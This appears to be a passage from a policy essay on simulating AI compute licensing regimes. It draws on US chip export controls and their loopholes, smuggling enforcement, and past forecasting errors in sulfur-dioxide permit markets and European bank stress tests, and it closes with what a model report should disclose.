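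BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 H100s, which would complete about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, far below the example's licensing threshold. The control can also apply to chips already in place if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule separately requires licenses for shipments to six countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with exceptions for some buyers.

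Developers and chipmakers found other gaps. The A800 and H800 stayed within the 2022 limits because their chip-to-chip connections were slower. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with one on performance density a year later. Quartz (2026) reports that the May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses. BIS maintains that they always did, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance that settled the matter.

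| Gap in the controls | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips redesigned to stay under the limit | October 2022 | October 2023 | 1 year |
| Purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | May 2025 | May 2026 | 1 year |
| Rented chips in foreign data centers | October 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years |

A model of the 2022 controls in which Chinese developers could only obey or smuggle would have left out a legal response. How quickly the authority closes gaps matters as much as which moves the model includes. If the example authority took a year to close a gap, a developer could finish a six-month project and start another. If it took as long as the rental rule did, the three-year goal would expire before the gap was closed.

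The new rule also allows a fairer test than any backtest, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Data centers that already supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. A modeler could publish predictions now of how many data centers apply, how many customers move to smaller clusters or other countries, and whether smuggling rises as legal rentals shrink. The predictions should include the chance that the rule fails in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

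### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide to licensing

Some differences suggest that evasion of a domestic license would be less of a problem than chip smuggling. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, and American officials can rarely punish the buyers, but an American developer has bank accounts, staff and data centers within reach of the courts. A developer can also apply for a license and wait, so it gains less by evading than a Chinese buyer, who has no legal way to own the best chips.

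Enforcement has also been weak. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, and smugglers probably made more profit than that from three known cases. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A well-funded licensing authority might do much better.

Chips are also easier to hide than training runs. Smugglers can split a shipment among dozens of sellers, but a developer has to connect the chips and power them. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, but if those are spread across many owners, no one may have gathered the 290,000 that the example's dangerous run needs today.

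Unlike the example regime, export controls and carbon markets can still be useful if they partly fail. For example, export controls may slow a rival down even if smugglers bring in a tenth of the chips it wants.

For these reasons, a licensing model shouldn't use smuggling volumes directly as its evasion rate. The record is more useful for estimating how quickly people find gaps, how long officials need to close them, and how large careful forecasters' errors are.

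### Predictions in other fields

Other regulators have longer records of comparing forecasts with outcomes. In a 2000 paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Predicted total costs were too high for about half the rules and too low for only three. But for rules from the two main US agencies, predicted costs per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as too high.

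The totals were wrong largely because the rules had less effect than regulators expected. Agencies had misjudged conditions before the rules took effect, and some firms did not comply. A licensing model could similarly overestimate the number of applicants. If half of the expected developers evade the regime, it will cost less than predicted but also protect less. A modeler who compared only the costs with the forecast would see the savings and miss the lost protection.

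Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, and unexpected innovation seems to be an important reason. The best-known case is the American market in sulfur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. Early forecasts commonly predicted permit prices of several hundred dollars a ton. At the first official auction in 1993, the lowest winning bid was $131, and by 1996 it was below $70. Cheaper rail transport had given power plants access to low-sulfur coal from Wyoming, largely for reasons unrelated to the permit market. The price rose above $1,500 in 2005, as stricter rules approached, and fell to less than a dollar by 2012 after court rulings and regulatory changes.

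A similar forecasting error would matter for tradable compute permits. In the example, the break-even detection probability is 16% when permits cost $500 million. If the price turned out to be a quarter of the forecast, that probability would fall to about 1%, and almost any enforcement would be enough. If the price were triple the forecast, the probability would rise to 40%.

Bank stress tests are closer in form to a simulated licensing regime, because they estimate how many institutions would survive a hypothetical crisis. In July 2010, European supervisors published results for 91 banks. Seven failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. That November, Ireland had to accept an €85 billion rescue program, with up to €35 billion set aside for its banks.

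The main problem was what the test left out, not its arithmetic. It measured whether banks had enough capital but not whether depositors and lenders would stay, and they withdrew their money that autumn. The scenario also ruled out a government default and applied losses on government bonds only to those that banks held for trading. Supervisors had reason to avoid a harsher scenario, because publishing one could have started a panic. An agency testing its own licensing bill would face a milder temptation to avoid harsh scenarios, so someone else should choose at least some of them.

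### What a model report should disclose

Most banks in the European tests published their government bond holdings with the results, so outside analysts could rerun the exercise with harsher losses. A report on a simulated licensing regime should allow the same by including the simulation's code and inputs, as the IAPS and CNAS researchers did. An authority may need to keep its true detection figures secret, but it can publish the range it tried and let a cleared reviewer run the simulation with the real ones.

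Agent-based modelers have a standard format for describing their models, the ODD protocol, which the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. A description in this format covers the model's purpose, actors and sequence of events, then its design principles, then its equations and starting values, so that a stranger can rebuild the model. For a licensing regime, the description should also list the moves that actors could not make, because a reader may recognize one as important.

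The report should state where every number came from. For the example regime, an honest list would be uncomfortable to read.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gain | 1.5 to 6 | The top is a published estimate; the rest is judgment |
| Compute for the dangerous capability today | 10^27 operations | Invented |
| Gain from evading | $500 million or $2 billion | Invented |
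| Extra cost of evading | $100 million | Invented |
| Monthly chance of detection | 3%, or 12% with the registry | Invented; a 25% detection rate for smuggling implies 1.2 to 2.4% |
| Length of an unlicensed project | 6 months | Invented |

Ranges need to be checked as carefully as single numbers. Epoch AI's report gives the detection rate for smuggling as 10 to 80% in the text but 10 to 60% in a note. Using 60% instead of 80% as the upper limit raises the lowest total in the simple calculation above from 176,000 to 235,000.

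Readers also need to know which results the authors used to adjust the model. If a modeler raises the smuggling rate until the output matches what happened in 2025, the match is no longer evidence that the model works. A fair test needs a year or country the modeler did not use for tuning. A report should also disclose failed tests, who paid for the work, and whether estimates that appear to agree share an author or a method.

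Authors should also give the odds that their whole approach is wrong. Grunewald and Fist put this at about 5%, which is more than most modelers do, though the elevenfold jump in their own median suggests a larger figure. The report should also give the date its information ends and name the events that would lead its authors to rerun the model, such as a court ruling against the November rule.
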